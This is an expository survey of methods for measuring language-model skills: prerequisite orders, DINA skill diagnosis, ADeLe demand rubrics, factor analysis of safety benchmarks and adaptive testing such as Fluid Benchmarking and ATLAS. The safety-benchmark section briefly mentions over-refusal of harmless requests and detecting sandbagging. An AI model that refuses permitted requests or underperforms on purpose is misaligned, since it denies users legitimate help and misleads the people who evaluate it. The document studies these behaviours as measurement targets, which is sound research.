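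Cui and colleagues tested whether language models that answer a question correctly also answer its prerequisite questions correctly. They gave their 4,118 questions to eight models and compared the results with the records of 18,066 students. Students answered 80% of questions correctly overall, and for 73% of their right answers, they also got every prerequisite question right. The best model, Qwen3-80B, answered 92.5% correctly, but it got every prerequisite question right for only 48% of its right answers.

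Passing every prerequisite is a harsh standard when there are 16 on average, since failing one is enough to miss it. The standard may also favour the students, who attempted only some of the questions, because they have fewer chances to fail a prerequisite if the calculation leaves out those they never attempted. The overall share of prerequisites passed is less sensitive to how many prerequisites are counted. If passing a question were unrelated to passing its prerequisites, and the prerequisites were about as hard as other questions, this share would equal the test-taker's accuracy.

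| Test-taker | Accuracy on all questions | Prerequisites passed, for questions answered correctly | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 1.4 |

For the stronger models, then, a right answer gives almost no information about the prerequisites. If a tester assumed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mastered every prerequisite of the questions it passed, the assumption would be wrong 15% of the time, barely less than the 16% of all questions that Sonnet fails. For students, who fail 20% of all questions, the same assumption would be wrong only 6% of the time.

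Faulty prerequisites are not the main explanation. A language model assigned the concepts to the questions, and a manual check of 400 questions found 79% of the assignments correct. On the questions that passed the check, the difference was still only 2 points for Sonnet, against 15 for students. A better objection is that some of the models' failures may have nothing to do with mathematics. The questions are translations from Chinese, and an unclear translation or a wrong answer key can affect a basic question as easily as an advanced one. Such failures would hide a real order, especially in strong models, which have few other failures.

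Models might also follow an order different from the human one, in which case a stronger model should pass nearly everything that a weaker one passes. Cui and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means that the stronger model passes everything the weaker one does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.38, while groups of weaker and stronger students scored close to 1. Part of that gap comes from the method, because a student group is counted as knowing a question if more than half its members pass it. This averages out individual slips, whereas each model's result includes its own. Open-weight models overlapped more with one another, perhaps because they share training data.

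A third experiment put worked examples of prerequisite questions into the prompt. This changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by between −0.6 and +0.7 points, and examples of the same skill helped more. The result is weak evidence against prerequisites, because the examples wouldn't help a model that already has the prerequisite skill.

Dependence is easier to find between the steps of a single task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2026) split ten tasks with images or video into 46 steps and tested 12 models. When the prompt included the correct answers to earlier steps, accuracy on tasks that mainly need reasoning rose from 41% to 72%, which suggests that more than half of the failures began in an earlier step. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three quarters of the errors remained.

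The 72% probably overstates the effect of getting the earlier steps right. Ten of the 12 models did better on the reasoning tasks even when the inserted answers were wrong, so some of the gain must come from seeing how the task breaks down. Hu and colleagues found that the step whose answer helped most was rarely the one that models did worst on. In one task, giving models the correct answer to one step raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%, although they did worse on a different step. A low score on an earlier step therefore doesn't prove that weakness on that step causes the later failures.

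These experiments show that a task can require several skills at once. Arda and colleagues give a similar example, a problem about trading books that needs two skills. Models with both solve it 74% of the time, and models with only one solve it 22% to 33% of the time. But such tasks are no evidence that one skill is a prerequisite for another, which would mean that a model cannot have the second skill without the first.

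### What a false prerequisite costs

Suppose a model has every skill in the chain except addition. It may have memorised multiplication tables, or learned to multiply by a method that doesn't involve adding. It passes multiplication, then fractions, then linear equations. Even with error-free answers, the tester wrongly credits it with all five skills after these three questions, because the assumed order made the test skip addition.

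Asking about addition would not necessarily help. Suppose the tester asks one question on each skill, with the same 10% error rate, and the model fails only the addition question. If the five skills were unrelated, that failure would lower the probability that the model can add from 50% to 10%. Under the chain, the probability is 99%, because three passes on later skills outweigh one failure and the true profile has a probability of zero, which no further evidence can raise.

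A tester can avoid this by treating the order as likely instead of certain. If the profile that lacks only addition starts with a probability of 1%, and the six profiles in the chain share the other 99% equally, the same five answers raise that probability to 32%. Failing a second addition question raises it to 80%. But the tester still has to ask about addition, and a test that follows the chain strictly never includes those questions.

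### Testing an order before relying on it

If one skill is a prerequisite for another, nobody should have the second without the first. Answers from many test-takers can contradict such an order, and *Hypothesis Testing for Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Ma and Xu, 2021) describes how to test it. The tester fits the diagnosis model to the answers twice, first with the share of test-takers fixed at zero for each skill profile that the order rules out, and then with all shares free. The second fit is always at least as good as the first. If it is much better, the order is probably false.

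The usual chi-squared test for whether the free version fits "much better" doesn't apply here, because a share cannot be negative. When there are two skills and the order is true, the free version estimates the share as exactly zero about half the time, and the improvement in fit is then zero. Ma and Xu derive a corrected distribution for this case, but in their simulations it could be inaccurate even with 10,000 test-takers when slips and guesses were rare. They recommend a parametric bootstrap instead. The tester simulates many sets of answers from the version that obeys the order, then fits both versions to each set. The p-value is the proportion of sets in which the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

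In simulations with 30 items and 200 to 1,000 test-takers, this method rejected true orders about 5% of the time, as intended, and almost always rejected false ones. But the false orders were easy to catch because all profiles were equally common, so with a chain of four skills, 11 of every 16 test-takers broke the order. In practice, an order may have only a few exceptions, which are much harder to detect.

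Ma and Xu also applied the method to an English exam with 2,922 test-takers and 28 items. Earlier researchers had often assumed that people learn word meanings before how sentences connect, and how sentences connect before word forms and grammar. The p-value for this order was 0.041, so a tester would reject it at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Failing to reject the order would not show that it is true, particularly in a small sample.

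To check whether addition is a prerequisite for multiplication, a test needs items that require multiplication but not addition. If every item that requires multiplication also requires addition, the test cannot distinguish a model that can only multiply from one that can do neither. A designer must include multiplication-only items on purpose, because anyone who trusts the prerequisite has little reason to use them. As long as the prerequisite holds, an item that requires both skills is exactly as informative as one that requires only multiplication.

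A method can also learn the order of prerequisites from the answers. Ma and colleagues, who warn that orders set by experts can be subjective and inaccurate, start with no order. Their method penalises small groups of test-takers until some disappear, then infers the order from the profiles of the groups that remain. They report good results in simulations, but note that an earlier method of this kind almost never recovered the true order in some simulated cases.

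For AI systems, the main obstacle is the small number of test-takers. The smallest sample in Ma and Xu's simulations was 200, and many AI studies have only a few dozen models. Suppose a tester could see the true profiles of 41 models, as many as in the study of medical specialties, and none of them broke the prerequisite order. At 95% confidence, up to 7% of all models could still be exceptions, even if the 41 were independent of one another. With 2,765 models, the limit would be about 0.1%. A new model trained in an unusual way may be an exception no matter how many older models followed the order, so a tester who uses the order to skip skills should still ask a few questions about them.

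## Who decides which skills a test measures, its designers or the data?

The methods described so far start from a list of skills. Designers can write that list themselves or infer it from test-takers' answers. Psychologists who build personality questionnaires have long had the same choice. In *deductive* design, they define what they want to measure and then choose items that fit the definitions. In *inductive* design, they start with a large pool of items, group those whose answers tend to correlate, and then decide what each group measures. In a third strategy, called *external* design, they keep the items that best separate two known groups, such as patients and healthy people, whatever the items are about.

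Psychologists have compared these strategies since at least 1967, when Hase and Goldberg published *The Comparative Validity of Different Strategies of Deriving Personality Inventory Scales*. In *Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories* (1978), Burisch built inductive, deductive and external scales from the same pool of items and compared them with peer ratings of 138 students on 21 traits. The choice of strategy made very little difference to how well a scale matched the ratings. The study concerned human personality, so it doesn't settle the question for AI skills, but it is a reason to judge a list of skills mainly by what it predicts.

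### Skills defined in advance

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) is a deductive system for language models (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*). It has 18 rubrics, each a written guide for rating one kind of demand an item makes, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it takes, which can make it harder without requiring another skill.

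Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, give the Sally-Anne test as an example. Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, a language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. The result resembles a Q-matrix with levels in place of ones and zeros, so an easy modular arithmetic item and an olympiad-level one can have different levels in the same column.

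The levels are based on the share of people who can answer a question correctly, so new AI models cannot shift the scale. At level 3, for example, a sample of 1,000 people should have about a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly, which means that about three people in 1,000 can do it. At level 1, a sample of ten should give the same chance, which means that about one person in four can do it.

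A tester estimates a model's logical reasoning ability from its success rate on items at each level of logical demand. If an item requires level-3 logic and level-5 physics, a model may fail it because of the physics. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an item towards level 3 of logical reasoning only if none of its other demands is above 3. They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates. If a model passes 95% of items at level 1, 90% at level 2, 75% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 25% at level 5, its ability is about 4, the level at which it fails half the items. Formally, ability is the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number as long as the curve starts near 100%.

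A profile of this kind needs no answers from other models, but it has two weaknesses. First, the labelled levels end at 5. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20, so the estimate for a model that still passes most level-5 items depends partly on that assumption. Second, an item with several demands at level 3 counts towards all of them. If most items with level-3 logic also need level-3 mathematics, a model that is weak only in mathematics will seem weak in logic too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how the demands are correlated and that some combinations of levels are rare.

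### How well the ratings predict success

The simplest way to predict a model's result on a new item is to compare the model's abilities with the item's demands. In the preprint's example, a model has abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4.

For their main predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues use a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees. They train a separate forest for each language model to predict success or failure on an item from its 18 demand ratings and a 19th rating for how hard the answer is to guess.

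The ADeLe Team reports the accuracy of these predictions for 15 models as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the model passed gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.82 (range 0.78 to 0.88) for new items from tasks in the training data and 0.80 (range 0.73 to 0.85) for tasks left out of it. The small drop is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over between tasks. According to the preprint, predictions based on the ratings were also more accurate than those of two methods that work from the text of the items, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

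This evidence supports the ratings of the items more than the profiles of the models, because the random forest never uses the 18 ability estimates. It also doesn't show that there are 18 separate abilities. When Zhou and colleagues kept only six of the 19 inputs, including the rating for guessing, AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 on average. Predictions were worse for whole new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the six-input version scored 0.82 on new items, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks.

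Ratings by rubric can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the demands of their items, and gave each benchmark a validity percentage. The highest was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. Nine scored 0%, including items from the SAT and LSAT, two American admission tests. Some of these benchmarks may be poorly designed, but the percentages could also be low because ADeLe's boundaries between abilities differ from those the designers used.

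A language model can also write the list of skills. ACE (Active learning for Capability Evaluation), for example, has a language model divide a subject into skills and generate tasks for each. The list is still written before there are any test answers, so it needs the same checks as one written by people.

### Skills inferred from correlations

The main inductive method is factor analysis, which identifies a few unobserved factors that could explain why scores on many tests are correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to eight safety benchmarks, which they also used for short tests and for detecting sandbagging. Their factors describe safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than capability. A model that refuses everything does well on a test of harmful requests, whatever its capabilities. But the method works the same way for skills.

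They first fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight values of θ, one per benchmark. The factor analysis used 134 models with a valid score on every item, so its input was a table with 134 rows and eight columns.

The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse these harmless ones more often.

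Factor analysis then treats each score as a weighted sum of factors plus a remainder specific to that benchmark:

θ_ij = λ_j1 F_i1 + λ_j2 F_i2 + … + e_ij

Here F_i1 is the level of model i on the first factor, and the loading λ_j1 is how strongly benchmark j reflects that factor. If there is only one factor and all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.95 for HarmBench, 0.94 for SORRY-Bench and −0.76 for OR-Bench-Hard would give a correlation of 0.89 between the first two, and correlations of −0.72 and −0.71 between each of them and OR-Bench-Hard, consistent with the results above. The method finds the loadings that best reproduce all 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks.

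One factor explained 47% of the variance in the 134 models' scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Adding factors never worsens the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. On the comparative fit index, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared the factors with those from 1,000 sets of random data. The third factor explained more variance than the third factor in random data typically does, and the fourth did not. But a variant of this test supported only two factors, as did one criterion in a second analysis that worked directly from the items. The researchers conclude that there are at least two factors and use three to describe the data.

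The correlations don't determine what the factors are. An analyst can replace two factors with their sum and difference, adjust the loadings, and reproduce the correlations equally well. The analyst chooses among these equivalent versions in a step called rotation, usually by looking for one in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor. The analyst then reads the benchmarks grouped under each factor and names it.

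| Name given to the factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

The scoring methods in the last column could also explain the groups. All four benchmarks in the first group use language models as judges, and the two in the third group are the only ones scored by matching fixed phrases. Part of what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm might therefore be a tendency to word refusals in ways that phrase matching recognises. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model as judge and repeating the analysis would test this.

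The names are also incomplete. The refusal strictness and truthfulness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01). If AHB reflected only the first and TruthfulQA only the second, their scores should be almost uncorrelated too, but they correlate at −0.56. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the loadings, not necessarily validated constructs.

### Why the sample of models matters

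Factor analysis can find only skills that vary among the models in the sample. A skill that every model has, or that none has, doesn't contribute to any correlation. In the study of medical specialties, for example, factor analysis of the profiles could not have found a specialty that every model had.

The sample also affects whether skills that do vary look like one ability or several. Suppose scores in algebra and geometry each equal general strength plus an independent component with a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest, general strength might have a variance of 4. The two scores then correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which looks like a single mathematical ability. Among only the strongest models, the variance of general strength might be 0.25. The correlation then falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the two scores look like separate abilities.

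Published studies disagree on how many factors underlie the capabilities of language models. The ADeLe Team cites a 2023 study that found three, another 2023 study that found one, and an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI that found two. The team attributes the disagreement mainly to different samples of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. The structure of abilities is much more stable in people, so psychologists can apply an old factor analysis to new test-takers with less risk.

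### Skills proposed from text and revised by answers

Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches in their DINA analysis of hard mathematics problems. They start with skills suggested by the text of the problems, then use the answers of 2,765 language models to correct the list of skills each problem needs.

The first stage groups the problems without using test-takers' answers. An embedding model converts each problem, together with its solution, into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering method then groups similar problems, with a strong penalty for mixing the seven official problem types, such as algebra and geometry. This produces 28 groups of at least ten problems each. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, describes the skill that each group seems to need, and the researchers check the description against frequent keywords. In the proposed Q-matrix,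 each problem needs only its group's skill.

The second stage fits DINA. Liu and colleagues give each entry in the Q-matrix a 90% prior probability of matching the proposal. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. For each language model and each skill, it calculates the probability that the model has the skill, given its answers and the current estimates of everything else. It then draws a one or a zero with that probability.
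2. For each problem and each skill, it does the same for the entry in the Q-matrix, combining the evidence from all the models' answers with the prior.
3. For each problem, it updates the slip and guess from the pass rates of the models that currently have all the required skills and those that don't. It averages the new estimates with earlier ones, so that the random draws matter less over time.

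With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them because it changes one entry at a time. In a simulation with 3,000 models, 2,000 items and 30 skills, the algorithm took about seven minutes.

The answers can easily outweigh the text. Suppose the proposal leaves equation solving out of a problem's skills, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 against adding it. If the slip is 0.5 and the guess is 0.15, a model that has every listed skill but cannot solve equations fails with probability 0.5 if the problem doesn't need equation solving, and 0.85 if it does. Each failure by such a model multiplies the odds in favour of the skill by 1.7, so five failures with no passes outweigh the prior. The real data may contain hundreds of such models.

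Some of the revisions make sense. One problem asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola. It was first grouped, based on its text, with problems about the range of functions. The algorithm then used the answers to add equation solving, which the solution does require. Another problem concerns two quadratic equations with a common root. The algorithm moved it from complex numbers to equation solving and the range of functions. Liu and colleagues explain that the solution includes a condition typical of complex numbers but doesn't need calculations with them. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the result. It would be better evidence if mathematicians compared the original and revised labels without knowing which was which.

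### What the simulations and real models show

Simulations can test whether the algorithm recovers the right profiles, since the true profiles are known. Liu and colleagues ran 100 simulations under each of 64 combinations of conditions, with between 500 and 3,000 simulated models in each run. They replaced a tenth of the entries in the proposed Q-matrix with random ones and zeros. The table shows how often the algorithm got every skill in a model's profile right.

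| Skills | Items | Slip and guess | Whole profiles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 96% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 51–61% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 92–94% |

Even in the hardest case, the algorithm was right about 98% of individual skills. But with 30 skills, an error rate of 2% per skill leaves at least one error in almost half of all profiles. Tripling the number of models from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the share of fully correct profiles only from 60% to 61%, while doubling the number of items raised it to 94%. Adding models did help the algorithm recover the Q-matrix, which it did almost perfectly with 1,500 or more.

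The real data have 28 skills, 903 problems and an average slip of about one half, which makes them similar to the hardest simulated case. Many of the real profiles probably contain at least one error. The simulations also assume that DINA is the right model and that the skills exist, so they cannot show that the 28 skills are real.

On the real data, average mastery was highest for problems with integer constraints and for common divisors and multiples, both at 0.50, and lowest for modular arithmetic, at 0.31. Qwen models were strong in nearly every skill. DeepSeek models were less even, averaging 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations. If the 0.20 figure is right, vector operations are the kind of specific weakness that a diagnostic test should find.

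Liu and colleagues support the estimates with a rank correlation of 0.96 between a model's average mastery and its percentage of correct answers. But both numbers come from the same answers, and a model that solves more problems will get credit for more skills under almost any set of labels. The correlation is therefore little evidence that the skill profile provides information beyond the total score.

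The sample also matters. Liu and colleagues removed 421 problems that fewer than 5% of models solved, which discarded much of the evidence about the rarest skills. They also removed models that solved fewer than 5% of the problems. This second filter may partly explain the strange result that models based on Llama 2 solved 28.5% of the remaining problems on average, while those based on the newer Llama 3 solved only 12.1%. The averages leave out the weakest models in each family, which may have been more common among those based on Llama 2.

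### What would show that a named skill is real?

A rubric such as ADeLe's may divide AI competence the way people would divide their own. Its categories come from research on humans, animals and AI, and its levels depend on how many people could solve an item. If an item's difficulty for people had no bearing on its difficulty for language models, the models' success rates would not fall as the level rose, so a steep fall is some evidence for the rubric. It isn't enough to show that the categories suit AI, though, because items that demand more logic often demand more of other skills too.

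Accurate prediction across many tasks is better evidence, but it supports a list of skills as a whole. According to the ADeLe Team, the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers then test which ones predict a model's results. Burisch found something similar for personality scales. If the initial choice matters little, several different lists may predict about equally well, and accurate prediction then cannot show that any one of them has the right boundaries between skills.

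Evidence for a single skill has to rule out general ability as the explanation. A tester could choose pairs of models with the same total score but different estimated levels of logical reasoning, then give them new items from another source. The model with the lower logic estimate should fail more of the items that need logic and do equally well on the others. If it does no worse on the logic items, the estimated difference was probably noise or specific to the original test.

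Training a model on one skill alone is an even more direct test, because it changes that skill while leaving most other things about the model the same. Suppose a model can read charts but cannot do arithmetic, and each item has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. If training gives the model arithmetic, DINA predicts that its success rate will rise from 20% to 90% both on items that need only arithmetic and on items that need both skills. Its success rate on items that need only chart reading should stay at 90%. If a model lacks both skills, the same training should leave its success rate at 20% on items that need both.

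The test items need a different format from the training examples, because otherwise the model may have learned only the format. Training a second copy of the model by the same amount on something unrelated would show how much of the improvement comes from training in general.

The same approach works for the safety factors. Suppose developers train a model to answer more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. If refusal strictness is a single tendency, the model should also answer more of the harmful requests in HarmBench. If its refusals there don't change, refusing harmless requests and refusing harmful ones are separable behaviours, even though they varied together in the 134 models.

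## How does an adaptive test choose its next question?

In the search along a chain of skills, the tester always asked about the skill that was most in doubt. Most adaptive tests apply the same idea to a single ability, θ, and draw on a bank of items with difficulties and discriminations estimated in advance. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a prior, a probability distribution for the ability before any answers. A common choice is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
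2. Pick the unused item whose answer should narrow the estimate most.
3. Give the item to the model and score the answer.
4. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule and take its mean or its peak as the new estimate.
5. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 2 requires a way to measure, before asking a question, how much its answer is likely to reveal.

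### Fisher information

For a single ability, the usual measure is Fisher information. Under the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance that a test-taker at the estimated ability passes. P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half. It falls towards zero as the result becomes certain, because an answer that the tester could have predicted adds little.

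If a model has an estimated ability of 0 and three items each have a discrimination of 1.5, the tester asks the item of difficulty 0 first because it is the most informative. With the prior above, a right answer raises the mean of the ability distribution to 0.53 and lowers its standard deviation from 1 to 0.85.

| Difficulty | Chance of passing at ability 0 | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 0.53 |
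|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

An item of difficulty 1 is now slightly more informative than another of difficulty 0, so the next question is harder. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to −0.53 and made the next question easier.

Information adds up over independent answers, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately

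SE = 1 / √(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of 1 / 0.3², or about 11.1. If every item matched the model's ability exactly, that would take about 20 items with a discrimination of 1.5, or about 45 with a discrimination of 1. Including the prior, which adds one unit of information, would reduce these figures by about two and four items respectively. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

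If items were chosen at random instead of adaptively, the test would need about 45 items rather than 20 to reach the same standard error. This assumes that the bank's difficulties run evenly from −3 to 3 and that every item has a discrimination of 1.5, which gives a random item an average information of 0.24 for a model of ability 0.

Guessing also makes a test longer. On four-option questions, where even the weakest model passes 25% of the time, the most informative item is one that the model being tested has a 68% chance of passing. At a discrimination of 1.5, that item provides only 0.35 units of information, so the ideal test needs about 32 items.

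Because the formula squares discrimination, an item with a discrimination of 3 can provide as much information as 2.25. That value falls to 0.41 if the item is one unit too hard for the test-taker, and to 0.02 if it is two units too hard, which is less than the 0.10 in the table. After a few answers, the ability estimate can easily be wrong by a unit or more, so the item that looks best at the estimated ability may be nearly useless at the true one.

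### Fluid Benchmarking: testing a model during training

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applies this loop to language models during training. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the two-parameter model, calibrated separately for each of six benchmarks on 102 other language models. It always picks the unused item with the most Fisher information.

The researchers show how the choice of items changes during the training of OLMo1-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint 50 items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Every checkpoint got the same first item. The earliest checkpoints failed it and got easier items next, while later ones passed it and got harder items. Nearly all the items were very easy at the beginning of training and most were hard by the end, so no fixed set of 50 could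 have suited both stages.

The researchers also tested random items, scored either way, to separate the effect of choosing items from the effect of scoring with θ. The table gives the results with 50 items, averaged over models and benchmarks. "Fluctuation" is the total movement of the score between successive checkpoints, divided by its net change over training. "Ranking error" is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that target the same capability.

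| Items | Score | Fluctuation | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Percentage correct | 19.1 | 15.2 |
| Random | θ | 15.7 | 11.1 |
| Adaptive | θ | 6.5 | 8.8 |

Adaptive selection accounts for most of the drop in fluctuation, and scoring with θ accounts for most of the drop in ranking error. Lower fluctuation is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the latest thousand training steps helped.

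Fluid Benchmarking can also stop once it reaches a set precision, instead of after a set number of items. In a demonstration on OLMo1-7B, the test stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway. The same standard error requires about the same total information, so the average item midway through training must have carried only about a quarter as much information as the average early item.

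### ATLAS: testing finished models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, present ATLAS, which tests models after training. They calibrated each of its five item banks on more than 3,000 language models. ATLAS adds a third parameter, c, to the two-parameter model:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a very weak model passes the item, for example by guessing. The difficulty b is now the ability at which the chance of passing is halfway between c and 1.

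The estimate starts at 0, so every model gets the same first item, the one with a difficulty closest to 0. After each answer, ATLAS ranks the unused items by Fisher information and draws one at random from the top five. Without the random draw, models with identical answers would get identical tests, and a few items would appear again and again.

ATLAS estimates ability with the posterior mean, the average of the updated distribution. The prior keeps this estimate finite even when a model has passed every item so far, whereas the ability that makes those answers most probable would be infinite. Testing ends when the standard error reaches a target, but never before 30 items or after 500.

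The best-known result is for HellaSwag, with a bank of 5,600 items. With a target standard error of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 items per model on 386 models left out of the calibration. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. When Li and colleagues relaxed the target to 0.2 or 0.3, the average test length fell to the 30-item minimum and the average difference rose slightly, to 0.163 and 0.165 respectively.

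The error of 0.157 is about twice the average of 0.08 that would be expected if a standard error of 0.1 captured all the uncertainty. Some of the difference may arise because Li and colleagues used another estimation method for the whole bank. The item parameters may also contribute. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information, or about 2.4 from each of 41 items, which is possible only if typical discriminations are above 3. Estimates that high may be partly due to chance, and the selection rule tends to choose items with high estimates. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average error was only 0.064 with the same target. Testers should therefore compare a given standard error with the actual errors on models left out of the calibration before using it as a stopping point.

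### Is the most informative item the best choice?

Both systems choose one question at a time, without planning ahead, and rely on an estimate that may be wrong. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025), in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, prove that this simple strategy is as good as any other in the long run. Their proof makes several assumptions:

- The test-taker has a single ability that stays fixed, and its answers are independent of one another once the questions are given.
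- The tester knows exactly how the chance of passing depends on ability minus difficulty. This dependence is the same for every item, so all items discriminate equally.
- The tester can ask a question of any difficulty within a range, and the most informative difficulty lies in that range.

Suppose the tester wants the estimate to be within a margin ε of the true ability. Kim and colleagues show that after T questions, the probability of missing by more than ε shrinks roughly as

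exp(−T × I* × ε² / 2)

where I* is the information in the best possible question. No method that eventually finds the right ability can make this probability shrink faster. They also consider a test that stops once the chance of missing by more than ε is at most δ. The expected number of questions then grows as 2 ln(1/δ) / (I*ε²), which is again the best possible rate.

The hard part of the proof is that choosing good questions requires a good estimate, which itself depends on having asked good questions. To deal with this, Kim and colleagues divide the test into two phases. The first takes up a negligible share of a long test but almost always brings the estimate close enough to the truth for the later questions to be nearly ideal.

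For the two-parameter model with a discrimination of 1, I* is 0.25. With a margin of 0.2, making the allowed chance of error ten times smaller should add about 460 questions, according to the formula. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, lowering that chance from 5% to 0.5% added 489 questions, for a total of 1,281.

These guarantees hold in the limit, as the number of questions grows without bound and the margin then shrinks towards zero, so they don't show that the strategy is best for a 20-item test. Real item banks also don't meet the assumptions, because their items differ in discrimination and may include few at the difficulty the tester needs.

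Even an optimal strategy may save few questions. At the 5% level, the adaptive test needed 792 questions on average. With a true ability of 0, a test that chose difficulties at random between −1 and 1 needed 849, or 7% more. The saving is larger if the bank covers a wider range of difficulties or has more discriminating items, as in the earlier comparison of 20 items with 45.

### Choosing questions for a skill profile

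Fisher information measures how an item responds to a small change in ability, so it doesn't apply when a skill is either present or absent. In that case, the tester keeps a probability for each skill profile and picks questions that should concentrate the probability on one of them. The usual measure of how spread out the probabilities are is Shannon entropy:

H = Σ π log₂(1/π)

The sum runs over all profiles, and π is the probability of each. As *Termination Rules for Variable-Length CD-CAT From the Information Theory Perspective* explains, entropy is highest when all profiles are equally likely and lowest when one is certain. With four profiles, the highest value is 2 bits and the lowest is 0.

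For each unused item, the tester calculates what the entropy would be after a right answer and after a wrong one, then averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. The tester picks the item with the lowest expected entropy. Testing can stop when the entropy falls below a limit or when one profile is probable enough.

The table applies this rule to the earlier DINA examples, with a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. It gives the expected drop in entropy, in bits.

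| Situation | Item that needs one skill | Item that needs all the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Two skills, each 50% likely | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The same two skills, after failing an item that needs both | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Four skills, each 90% likely | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The calculation supports the earlier suggestion that a tester who expects few gaps should start with compound items and follow up failures with single-skill ones.

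Another approach is to look for items that separate the likeliest profile from its rivals. If the likeliest profile passes an item with probability P and a rival passes it with probability Q, the Kullback–Leibler distance between them is

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

The distance is zero when both profiles have the same chance of passing, and it grows as their chances move apart. An early rule added up the distances from the most likely profile to all the others and chose the question with the largest total. In *When Cognitive Diagnosis Meets Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Cheng (2009) built adaptive tests for skill profiles instead of a single ability. Cheng's rule multiplies each distance by the current probability of the other profile, so that the test doesn't use questions to rule out profiles that earlier answers have already made unlikely.

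The weights can change which question comes next. In the worked diagnosis, the model failed a question that needed both A and B, then passed one that needed only A. "A only" was then the most likely profile, at 64%. Without weights, the next question should test B, which has a total distance of 3.9 bits, compared with 3.3 for another question on A. With weights, the next question should test A again, by 0.47 to 0.43. The model could have guessed its right answer, so the profiles that lack A still have a combined probability of 28%, compared with 22% for those that include B. The entropy rule also chooses another question on A.

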